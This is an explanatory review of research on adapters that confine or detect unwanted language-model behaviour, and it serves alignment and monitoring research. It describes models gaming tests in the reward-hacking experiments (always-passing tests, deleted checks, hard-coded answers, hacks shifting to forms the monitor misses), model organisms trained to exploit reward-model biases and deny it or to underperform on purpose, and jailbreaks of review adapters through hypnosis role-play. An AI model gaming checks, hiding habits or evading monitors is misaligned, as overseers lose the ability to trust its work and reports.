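Each adapter is a small group of extra neurons beside the layer's MLP, the part of a block that processes each token separately. It computes

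g(x) = W₃(SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x)

where SiLU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative values and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter had 64 neurons per layer, and the two together added about 0.7% to the parameter count.

Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters, but these separated the behaviours less well. They think this is because two LoRA adapters on the same matrix W add up to a single change, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could be any matrices, the loss would depend only on their sum, so every unflagged example would push both in the same direction. Low-rank adapters are close enough to this case that they learn similar things. MLP adapters avoid the problem because each has its own hidden neurons. They should also have an advantage as monitors, because the rewriting that scrambles a higher-rank LoRA adapter's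 internal values without affecting its output would change an MLP adapter's output. An MLP adapter's neurons therefore stay identifiable, apart from their order and scale.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. With both adapters on, the model attempts tasks in the target environment, where hacking earns reward.
2. A monitor flags the attempts it recognises as hacks, without changing their reward.
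3. With only the retain adapter on, the model attempts tasks in an anchor environment, which resembles the target environment but offers no way to hack.
4. The optimiser updates the adapters, with the gradients multiplied as follows.

| Attempt | Adapters switched on | Retain adapter's gradient | Forget adapter's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target environment, not flagged | Both | × 1 | × 1 |
| Target environment, flagged | Both | × 0 | × 2 |
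| Anchor environment | Retain only | × 1 | none |

The doubling makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, flagged hacks would be reinforced less than unflagged ones, and the monitor would indirectly become part of the reward.

The method also changes how it judges each attempt. The underlying algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a flagged hack and an honest success each earn 1, and two honest failures earn 0. The average is 0.5, so the three honest attempts would score +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the retain adapter would receive more discouragement than encouragement. GRAFT leaves the flagged attempt out of the average, which becomes 1/3. The honest attempts then score +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which sum to zero. (GRPO also divides these scores by their spread.)

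When training ends, developers delete the forget adapter and deploy the frozen model with only the retain adapter. The anchor environment is included because the target environment never trains this configuration. Leaving out the anchor environment made no significant difference to Qwen3-8B, but in tests of a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments, task performance fell almost to zero in two of them.

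### What happened to reward hacking

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model returns its solution and the code that tests it, and earns full reward if the two agree. It can therefore cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the check that each number appears exactly once, or by substituting an easier problem. The researchers deliberately made the monitor catch every test that always passes and no other hack.

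| Model | Attempts that hacked |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Trained with a penalty for flagged hacks | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | about 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the hack that the monitor could detect, but the model learned to delete the number check instead. A developer relying on that monitor would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating. With GRAFT, the model kept using the detectable hack during training, and removing the forget adapter eliminated almost all of that behaviour. On a version of the task that ruled out cheating, the deployed model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model. The 22% result shows that adding two adapters and deleting one is not enough without routing.

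These figures average eight training runs for GRAFT and three for the other trained models. GRAFT's advantage also depended on the environment. When only half the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting, which means instructing the model to misbehave during training and dropping the instruction afterwards, did as well as GRAFT.

The forget adapter sometimes affected hacks it had not been trained on. On LeetCode programming problems presented in a similar format, the Countdown-trained model hacked 39.6% of the time with both adapters on, mostly by hard-coding the expected answers, a hack that was impossible in Countdown. The rate was 9.9% with the forget adapter removed and 11.5% for the starting model. But in four of five variants that changed the format more, the adapter changed the hacking rate by at most about two percentage points relative to the starting model. The adapter's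 learned behaviour seems tied to a particular kind of prompt.

Results in the toy environments also depended on which hacks the monitor could detect. In an arithmetic task where the model earned extra reward for using words such as "indeed" and "actually", GRAFT nearly eliminated hacking with the original monitor. When the researchers swapped the words the monitor could and could not detect, the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time.

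The largest test used Qwen3-32B and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates recorded examples instead of earning rewards. The recordings showed other AI models doing coding tasks, and half of them contained reward hacking. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the hacks and left the rest mixed in with the honest work. They then gave each model 99 new tasks and prompted it to look for ways around the intended solution. The GRAFT model hacked on none of them. The model before fine-tuning and a model trained only on honest recordings each hacked on about 30%, and a version of GRAFT without routing hacked on about 80%.

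This striking result comes from a small experiment, with one training run per method and one attempt per task in the test with the prompt. Zero hacks in 99 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did. The labels also missed hacks at random, whereas a real monitor tends to miss particular kinds.

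The frozen weights alone hack on about 30% of tasks when prompted, so they must contain much of the ability to hack. The deployed GRAFT model has the same frozen weights plus the retain adapter, which must therefore be suppressing hacking that the frozen weights would otherwise produce. Removing the forget adapter worked even though the ability to hack was not confined to it.

### Why the retain adapter learned so little hacking

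GRAFT stops flagged hacks from updating the retain adapter, but unflagged hacks earn full reward and update both adapters. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why so little of this hacking remained after removal.

Pre-empted exploration is the best-supported explanation. A model that already earns full reward with a visible hack gains little by looking for another. In Countdown, the hacks that the monitor couldn't detect never became common during training, which fits this explanation. But it cannot explain the 32-billion-parameter result, because the training examples there were fixed. It also cannot explain the toy environments in which the model kept producing undetectable hacks.

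With inoculation, the retain adapter would learn less from each unflagged hack. If the model assigns probability p to the next token of a training example, the gradient at that token's output score has size 1 − p. If the forget adapter has learned from flagged hacks and raises p from 0.1 to 0.9 for a token in an unflagged hack, the gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the retain adapter learns much less from that token. The evidence for this in GRAFT is indirect. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, GRAFT did better than a method that relies on inoculation from a fixed adapter, which suggests that inoculation was not the only cause of GRAFT's results. However, each method had only one run.

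If the forget adapter already has features related to hacking, an unflagged hack may strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter, an effect called absorption. *Gradient Routing* proposed this to explain why routing a few examples affected many related ones. In one of its experiments, researchers trained a small model on children's stories and then tried to remove its knowledge of stories about forests and trees. Routing still worked when they had labelled only some of those stories, and it worked better than deleting the labelled ones from the training data. With incomplete labels, removal failed when each kind of story had its own separate module, because the module for ordinary stories could not use the forest module's features and had to learn them itself from the unlabelled forest stories.

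Shilov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and reserved a few units in each layer for Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved units, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, less than 1% of what the model could have learned from the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

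Shilov and colleagues measured gradients with all masking switched off to see which weights each language updated. Spanish text mainly updated the Spanish units, as absorption predicts. However, the model had been trained with perfect labels, so the measurement doesn't show absorption happening during training with missing labels. The remaining weights received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

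Spanish and English are also easier to tell apart than cheating and honest programming. When Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in exploratory toy experiments, the gradients did not clearly separate between the two adapters, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

If absorption occurs, unflagged hacks pass through the forget adapter, and a monitor reading the adapter might catch them. If pre-empted exploration explains the result, the adapter may have learned only the hacks that the original monitor could already detect. Nobody has tested which prediction is right.

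### Inoculation adapters

An inoculation adapter learns the unwanted behaviour before the main training begins. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that mix the unwanted trait with a wanted one. Because the frozen adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. They discard the frozen adapter at deployment.

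In one of nine experiments, Riché and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned on other subjects. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations whose answers another model had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. The adapter reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model answered in French about as often with either method.

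Across the nine experiments, the basic adapter was among the strongest at suppressing the unwanted trait, but it also weakened the wanted one more than inoculation prompting did. The confidence intervals were too wide to show how large its advantage was. Control experiments suggest that the adapter's content matters. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size had almost no effect, and one carrying an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait much less. Data from a different source worked about as well as data matched to the task, which makes the method easier to apply.

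Inoculation adapters also work where prompts do not, because a prompt can elicit only what the model is already able and willing to do. When the unwanted trait was writing in an unfamiliar cipher, inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning it, but the adapters largely did. Prompting also left hidden triggers, so instructions that resembled the training prompt, or even negated it, brought the unwanted behaviour back. The basic adapter added no such triggers in the three experiments that tested for them.

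GRAFT differs by training its forget adapter alongside the retain adapter, so the forget adapter can learn new hacks as the model discovers them during reinforcement learning. Riché and colleagues did not test their method in that setting. An inoculation adapter's purpose is more clearly defined, however, because it learns only from examples of the unwanted trait.

That does not make it a good detector. An adapter that has seen only bad examples has had no training to stay inactive on good ones, and might respond equally to both. One variant adds a gate that adjusts the adapter's strength at each token:

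B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), with g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

Each entry of g(x) lies between 0 and 1 and scales one of the adapter's internal values. Training adjusts the gates only to reduce the loss on data that show both traits together, so their values may not distinguish good answers from bad or indicate how relevant the unwanted trait is to each token. Riché and colleagues discard the gates at deployment and do not test them as detectors.

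### Removing a module or reading it

A developer who has confined a behaviour to a module can delete the module, but then the live model has no module activity to monitor. The developer can instead keep the module and monitor it, but it can then still produce the behaviour. No experiment has compared the two options, so the rest of this comparison is inferred from the training methods and the removal results.

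Removing the forget adapter reduced hacking in Countdown from 38% to 1.6%. If a developer instead kept the adapter and blocked every answer that triggered an alarm, the alarm would have to catch about 96% of hacks to let through as few as removal does. It would also block some honest answers, which removal avoids. Using the module as a monitor is therefore hard to justify for a behaviour that nobody wants at all.

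False alarms are likely because none of these methods directly trains the module to be inactive on harmless text. GRAFT updates the forget adapter on unflagged attempts, including honest ones, and Ward and colleagues note that the adapter may learn part of the real task. Shilov and colleagues switch off their reserved units for text labelled as harmless, so those units never learn how to respond to it. Penalising the module's activation on harmless examples might help, but would make the module partly a trained detector.

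A separate scoring pass could avoid having to choose. The deployed model would run without the forget adapter, and a second copy with the adapter switched on would process the finished text. A monitor could read the adapter's neurons in that copy, or compare the probabilities that the two versions give to the text y after prompt x:

s = log P(y | x, both adapters) − log P(y | x, retain adapter only)

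A token with a probability of 0.05 in the deployed model and 0.20 with the forget adapter adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the score. A high total means that the forget adapter makes the text more likely. Text sampled from the deployed model will score below zero on average, because that model tends to give its own text a higher probability than any other model does. The developer would therefore have to set the threshold using the scores of harmless answers.

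The second pass can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but it cannot reuse the deployed model's KV cache, because the forget adapter changes activations from the first layer onwards. Computing the adapter's output inside the deployed model without adding it to the activations would take less compute and leave the text and the cache unchanged. However, the adapter's readings in later layers might be unreliable, because the activations there would lack its own earlier contributions, and it was never trained on such activations.

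Either way, the module no longer helps to produce the text. It becomes an outside detector, so the monitor is no longer guaranteed to read part of the computation that produces the answer. The module would need to outperform a linear probe to justify the extra training.

The hacks that survive removal are likely to be the hardest for such a monitor to catch. Suppose 90 of every 100 hacks depend on the module and 10 come from other parts of the model, so deleting the module prevents only the 90. The monitor then has to detect the other 10 using a module that played no part in producing them. It might still do so, but successful removal is not evidence that it will. This is a practical concern because, in the LeetCode results, the model still hacked on 9.9% of problems after the forget adapter was removed.

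A capability can also arise from general knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train models from scratch with a removable module for each restricted subject. With the module for one category of children's story removed, their model performed as well on those stories as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model never trained on those stories matched an ordinary model 65% of the way through, so most of this ability came from other stories. An alarm on the module could therefore miss a restricted capability that a model puts together from what it learned elsewhere. Watts and Sokol acknowledge the problem but expect the dedicated module to be easier for a model to use.

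Keeping a module and monitoring its activity makes more sense for capabilities that some users legitimately need. Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language, and could switch on any combination for a given user. A company could remove the virology module for the public but keep it for vetted researchers and monitor its activity when they use the model. An alarm would indicate that the model was drawing on virology, but the company would still have to judge whether the work was legitimate. Before relying on these alarms, the company would need to measure how active the module is on ordinary text, because Roland and colleagues sometimes switch on a random module during general training, so it learns from that text too.

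## Adapters trained only to detect

A detection adapter, unlike a module that absorbs unwanted behaviour, learns from labelled good and bad examples, so it is trained to give harmless text a low score. If it runs while the model writes, it can raise an alarm in the middle of an answer, but it can also change the answer. Developers can avoid this by running it only after the answer is finished, though the alarm then comes later.

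### Detecting invented facts as the model writes

Obeso and colleagues built a hallucination detector from a linear probe and LoRA adapters. It runs during generation, and training it required a label for every token. To produce the labels, they had models write long, detailed answers to factual questions, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to identify each entity and check whether any source supported it. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. On Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The same system produced the test labels for long answers, so its mistakes affect the detector's scores there.

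The detector gives each token i a probability pᵢ of belonging to an invented entity. The detection loss is

L_det = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

The first sum covers all tokens and the second covers entities s. The label y is 1 for an invented entity and 0 otherwise. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p when y is 1 and −log(1 − p) when y is 0. The weight a is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, since most tokens are outside entities.

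The second sum is there because an entity's error often lies in only one of its tokens. Suppose an invented date has three tokens, and the detector scores them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before the weight a is applied, the date adds 4.71 to the loss if every token counts, even though the detector has flagged the incorrect digits, but only 0.11 if just the highest score counts. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the detector first learns from every token and then concentrates on the most informative ones.

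The full loss adds the penalty that limits changes to the model's own output:

L = (1 − λ) L_det + λ L_KL

L_KL is the KL divergence of the model's distribution with the adapters, p, from its distribution without them, p₀, averaged over tokens. For each token, the divergence is Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/p₀(v)), where v runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the adapters improved detection on nearly every measure:

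| Test set | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | Linear probe, recall at 10% false positives | LoRA probe, recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.867 | 0.905 | 64.5% | 72.3% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.873 | 0.906 | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.948 | 0.983 | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.864 | 0.875 | 68.8% | 64.8% |

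Most of the detection performance comes from the linear probe. On LongFact, the adapters added 0.038 to the probe's score. Semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, reached an AUROC of only 0.714. In mathematics, which has no entities to label and which the detector never saw in training, the adapters raised AUROC slightly but lowered recall at the threshold that matters.

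A detector trained on one model also worked on text from another. Obeso and colleagues ran other models' answers through the model the detector was trained on, and AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC for that model's own answers. Detectors built on larger models did better, and answers from smaller models were easier to judge. This suggests that the detector mostly compares the text with what its own model has learned about the world. If it relied on a trace left by inventing something, it should have failed on answers its model did not write.

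### How the adapter changes the model it watches

Obeso and colleagues measured the side effects on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They used GPT-4.1 to compare the adapted model's answers with the original's, and tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate against the original | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (model unchanged) | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
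| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, weight 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without a penalty, the model lost about 7 points on MMLU, and its answers became clearly worse. A KL penalty with λ = 0.5 removed the damage and kept about 90% of the improvement over the linear probe. The language-modelling penalty, which rewards the adapted model for predicting the training text, is a poor substitute, since raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the KL divergence.

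However, the headline scores for the 70B model come from adapters trained with the language-modelling penalty at weight 0.01. With that setting, the 8B model lost nearly two-thirds of its comparisons with the original. A developer who wanted the 70B model's AUROC of 0.905 might have to accept worse answers, or use the KL penalty and probably lose a little detection accuracy. The standard tests also ran the detector over answers written by the original model. In deployment the adapted model writes the answers, so a large change in its behaviour would make those test results less relevant.

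One experiment ran the detector live, with the KL penalty at 0.5. The system stopped and declined to answer as soon as any token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B without the detector gave about 21 right and 55 wrong answers per 100 questions. With the detector, it gave about 10 right and 9 wrong, so the system avoided most of the errors but also lost more than half of the correct answers.

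Some adapters avoid the side effects by leaving the computation that produces the answer unchanged. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes ToRA, a safety adapter that scores tokens on a separate branch during generation. The branch starts at the first layer with an adapter and uses the generator's weights and KV cache. *RedVisor* (2026) puts a gated adapter only at the top of the model and uses it to scan for prompt injection, instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. Closing the gate restores the original model exactly. But the reasoning written during the scan stays in the context, so it can still influence the answer.

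A simpler way to avoid changing the answer is to let the model finish it and then ask the model about it. Obeso and colleagues asked models whether particular sentences in their long answers contained a hallucination, and got AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68. Fine-tuning LoRA adapters to answer the question barely helped. Asking afterwards therefore does not guarantee good detection, although these scores are for whole sentences and are not directly comparable with the entity scores above.

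### Split Personality Training

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, had much better results with questions about misbehaviour. They train a LoRA adapter to write a review of the model's answer that ends with PASS or FAIL. The adapter is off while the model answers. Afterwards, the system replaces the token that ends the model's turn with a special marker, adds an instruction specifying what kind of fault to look for, and switches the adapter on. The system deletes the review before the conversation continues, so it cannot affect later answers either.

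Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes the training reviews. For each task, Claude writes a neutral system prompt and one that encourages a fault. If the task is to review a user's essay, for example, the second prompt might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user. The target model answers under each prompt, and Claude compares the answers, knowing which prompt produced each one, which a reader of the answer would not know. Claude then writes the review as the target model's own account of what it did and why. After filtering, this gave 28,321 examples from six models, covering 11 topics that included sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking.

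The main test used a model organism based on Llama-3.3-70B. Researchers had trained it to exploit made-up biases in a reward model, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations in parentheses, and then to deny doing so. Half of the test answers exploited one of these biases. Each accuracy figure in the last column is the average of the two before it.

| Reviewer | Bad answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Accuracy |
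|---|---|---|---|
| The model organism without an adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B without an adapter | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter on for the whole conversation, trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter on for the whole conversation, trained on the organism's answers | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Adapter on only after the answer, trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
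| Adapter on only after the answer, trained on the organism's answers | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The training data drawn from the organism's answers left out reward hacking and three related topics. Accuracy was still 96.0%, so the adapter had learned to recognise more than the faults in its training examples. In tests on other models, however, adapters detected fabricated statistics very poorly unless the training data included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may fabricate a number without representing it as false, in which case there would be nothing for a review to reveal.

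Dietz and colleagues trained each version once, tried two to four instructions for each, and reported the best result. For adapters trained on the organism's answers, the choice of instruction changed accuracy by up to 9 percentage points, so some of the figures may be too high. The best version's false-positive rate of 4.7% is also high for routine use. A monitor could use the probability of the word FAIL as a score, with a stricter threshold, but the researchers counted only the final word.

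An attacker can target the review as well as the answer, because the adapter processes the user's text. In 30 jailbreak attempts aimed only at the main model, the review never passed a harmful answer. Attacks aimed at the review succeeded after about four attempts on average, usually with a role-play involving hypnosis. Adding a sentence to the instruction about being jailbroken stopped all 50 further attempts on Qwen3-32B. None of five such changes helped on Gemma-3-27B.

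### Why leaving earlier tokens unchanged reduced accuracy

When the adapter is on for the whole conversation, the model has to process the finished conversation again, and the adapter changes the activations at every token. When it is on only from the marker onwards, it works with the activations that the original model produced and can reuse the original KV cache. This second version did 9 to 11 points worse, even though it has the real record of how the model produced the answer.

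Dietz and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, which compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens. An adapter that covers the whole conversation can learn to strengthen signs of misbehaviour in the keys and to make later queries match them. If the keys of earlier tokens are fixed, the adapter can change only the later queries. They propose reserving some neurons to process the conversation for the adapter without feeding back into the model's own computation, but they have not tested this.

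The two versions that left earlier tokens unchanged also made different mistakes. The one trained on ordinary Llama's answers missed 22% of the bad answers, while the one trained on the organism's answers caught nearly all of them but flagged 22% of the clean ones. An adjustable threshold might have narrowed the gap between these two versions, and perhaps between them and the other adapters.

The restriction does not always reduce accuracy. *Glance* (2026) uses an activated LoRA, an adapter that switches on only after a given token, to rank documents by how well they match a search query. On two benchmarks the activated adapter scored 0.740 and 0.351, against 0.744 and 0.351 for an otherwise identical adapter that was always on. Relevance to a query may be easy to read from ordinary activations, whereas a habit the model has been trained to deny may need more processing to detect.

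### What 96% accuracy says about hidden knowledge

Dietz and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of latent knowledge, information that a model holds but does not reveal in its answers. The reviews do contain some of this knowledge, as they often name the specific bias that the answer exploited and sometimes a fictional study from the organism's training documents. Nobody outside that training would know these details, so they must come from the model.

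It is less clear that the adapters' reports come from the activations behind the particular answer. The model organism learned the list of biases in training, so the list is in its weights and could help it recognise a bias, such as giving a population in parentheses, in anyone's text. When Dietz and colleagues switched the adapter on in an empty conversation and asked the model about itself, it often listed its biases, with no earlier answer to draw on. The most accurate adapters were also the ones that altered the activations from the original answer.

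The comparison with ordinary Llama does not show whether the organism's accuracy comes from the activations from writing the answer, because ordinary Llama had no training in writing reviews and had also never learned the biases. It still flagged 46.1% of the bad answers, so they were not invisible from outside, although Dietz and colleagues describe them that way. A fairer comparison would be to train ordinary Llama on the same reviews and give it the list of biases. Another useful test would be to have the organism review answers written by a different model, some of them edited to include the biases. If accuracy stayed high, the activations from writing the answer could not explain it.

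Dietz and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to estimate how much a model's knowledge of its reasoning behind a particular answer contributes to accuracy. They trained Gemma-3-12B on reviews of its own answers, then swapped the system prompts in the test set so that each answer followed a prompt that had not produced it. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. When they trained and tested Gemma on Qwen3-14B's answers instead, the swap reduced accuracy by 4.5 points. Gemma had not written those answers, so they attribute the 4.5 points to surface cues and the remaining 4.7 to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. This assumes that surface cues matter equally in both sets of answers. If Gemma's answers contain more clues about their prompts, the 4.7-point estimate is too high.

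Dietz and colleagues also compared the adapter with linear probes on Qwen3-14B, using 720 examples from nine topics. On topics seen in training, the adapter was 93.9% accurate and the best probe 88.2%. On new topics, the scores were 90.6% and 81.0%. Besides its extra capacity, the adapter has the advantage of an instruction that specifies which fault to look for. The probe uses activations from the answer, before that instruction appears. Tests that gave the probe the same information would show how much of the gap on new topics comes from the adapter itself.

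### Testing the value of the original computation

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, supply some of the missing controls. Their monitor is an activated LoRA. At token t, an adapted layer with input h computes

(W + mₜ(α/r)BA)h

where mₜ is 0 before a marker token and 1 from the marker onwards. The monitor therefore receives the conversation exactly as the original model processed it. After the marker comes a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour, and the probability of "yes" is the score. The adapters in the main experiments have rank 1.

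In the first task, which tests for sycophancy, the model reads a personal story and answers A or B to say whether its author was in the wrong, without writing out any reasoning. The user includes a hint, such as a remark that the author seems to be at fault. Oldfield and colleagues also ran each story without the hint. They kept only cases where the model gave the hinted answer, so every conversation given to the monitor ends with the model agreeing with the user. The monitor has to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

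To find out whether the original computation helps, the researchers trained monitors on three altered versions of each conversation:

- a paraphrase of the story, followed by the original answer;
- the exact original text, packed into a single user message with tags to show who wrote what;
- the exact original conversation, after a system prompt saying that it is a replay.

In each version, the model processed the same or similar text but did not repeat the original computation exactly. The monitors still had to predict the model's behaviour in the original conversation.

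The comparison makes sense only if such a monitor can read activations. To check this, Oldfield and colleagues added or subtracted a fixed random vector in the model's residual stream and trained monitors to distinguish the two cases. The monitors succeeded even though the text gave no clue, so the results on sycophancy do not reflect a general inability to read the model's internal state.

| What the monitor uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
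|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer to the question, no adapter | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Margin between the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased conversation | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Conversation packed into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Conversation after a new system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

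These AUROC figures are averages over five runs. The original computation scored highest on every model, but it beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. On Gemma-4-12B the difference was about 0.004, and its confidence interval included zero. With a threshold chosen on separate data, the difference could be larger, up to 0.04 in F1 on Qwen3-32B.

The margin row uses only the difference between the log-probabilities of A and B in the original run, without a trained monitor. The theory is that a model with little confidence in the hinted answer might have chosen the other one without the hint. This difference did better than the monitors trained on paraphrases.

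The margin was much less reliable on a second task, in which an agent decides whether to accept a proposed code change. An attacker adds a note claiming that a human has approved the change, and the monitor must tell whether the agent would have rejected it without the note. On Qwen3-14B, the margin scored 0.56, while the monitor with the original computation scored 0.94. On Gemma-4-12B, the margin scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. The original computation again beat the best altered version by only about 0.01 on both models. The two larger models accepted or rejected nearly every change, so there was too little variation to test.

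Access to the original computation mattered more for the small group of stories where paraphrasing changed the answer the model gave without the hint. Every monitor did worse on these stories, and the margin's AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower than on the others. The monitor with access to the original computation did best on all four models, often by a wider gap than in the full test, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only about 125 to 170 test examples per model. Access probably mattered more here because the model was close to undecided, so small differences in context could change its answer. A replay in another format might then not reproduce whatever settled the answer the first time.

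In another experiment on Qwen3-14B, the monitor received only the conversation without the hint and had to predict whether adding the hint would change the answer. The original computation still helped, so the advantage does not seem to come from a trace of the model following the hint.

These results narrow the claim that activations reveal hidden knowledge. Information about misbehaviour can be in the text, in the model's weights, or only in the activations of one particular run. Oldfield and colleagues found that, for these tasks, very little is lost without the activations from that run. A model that processes nearly the same conversation again will recompute much of the same information. Their altered versions still used the same model, so the results do not show that an outside model reading the text would do as well.

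A developer could therefore probably have a monitor replay a saved conversation through a copy of the model and lose little accuracy. Extending that conclusion to long tasks would be risky, because Oldfield and colleagues studied single-letter answers with no reasoning. An agent that works for hours makes many decisions, some of them close, and a replay might miss what decided them. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors also left earlier tokens unchanged, which was the less accurate arrangement in Dietz and colleagues' tests.

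### Adapters that report habits instead of scoring answers

If much of the relevant knowledge is in the weights, an auditor can ask about it directly, without waiting for a bad answer. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train an adapter for this purpose. They start with one base model M and fine-tune hundreds of copies, each with a known habit, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then train a single LoRA adapter A on all the copies together, minimising

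−log P(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

averaged over copies i, where Δᵢ is the frozen change that gave copy i its habit, x is a general question about the model's behaviour and y is a description of the habit. Because A is the same for every copy, it cannot simply memorise one answer. It has to make each model produce a description that fits that model. A second stage of training rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones.

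An introspection adapter's output describes the model and does not depend on whether a particular answer to a user is good or bad, so the adapter is an auditing tool that developers would run after fine-tuning, not a runtime monitor. AuditBench is a set of 56 models that had hidden habits and had been trained not to reveal them. On these models, an AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model and needed only one to be correct.

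Shenoy and colleagues also tested the reward-hacking organism used in the Split Personality Training experiments. Across 100 general questions, the adapter drew out 16 of the organism's 52 habits, compared with 2 without the adapter. It never reported their shared aim, which is to score well with the reward model. A list of 16 habits would give an auditor plenty to investigate, but it would not identify which of the model's answers to block.

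The adapter's main weakness is false reports. Shenoy and colleagues found that on models without an implanted habit, it tends to describe habits from its own training set. This limits the results for two models that deliberately underperform on tests. The adapter reported some form of underperformance in 33.0% of its responses about them, but also in 15.8% of its responses about AuditBench models that had no such habit.

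Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a new adapter for each model they audit. Their method, SAR, needs the data used to fine-tune the model. It averages the model's activations on prompts from that data, subtracts the average on ordinary prompts, and treats the result as the direction v of whatever the model learned. The adapter's loss is

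L = L_CE + λ_A · max(0, η − cos(h, v)) + λ_S · max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

with the last two terms averaged over several layers. L_CE is the usual next-token loss on general questions and partial answers about the model's behaviour, none of which mention the habit. The second term moves the activations h towards v while the model answers. On its own, this could make a model with a habit of switching to French reply in French instead of reporting the habit. The third term counteracts that by keeping h close to s, a direction that separates describing a behaviour in plain English from performing it.

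Across eight fine-tuned Qwen3-14B models, SAR described the target behaviour for 66% of questions on average and the introspection adapter for 39%. A question counted as a success if any of five responses matched. SAR's responses named a wrong behaviour 29% of the time, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter. The introspection adapter scored perfectly on some behaviours and zero on others.

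SAR has the advantage of using each model's training data, but it might merely repeat what is in that data. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked this by auditing one model at several stages of training. When the model had barely learned to switch to French, SAR reported the habit for at most 8% of questions. Once the model switched reliably, SAR reported it for more than half. The data were the same throughout, so the reports must depend on what the model had learned. However, they seldom give the correct trigger and often name a false one.

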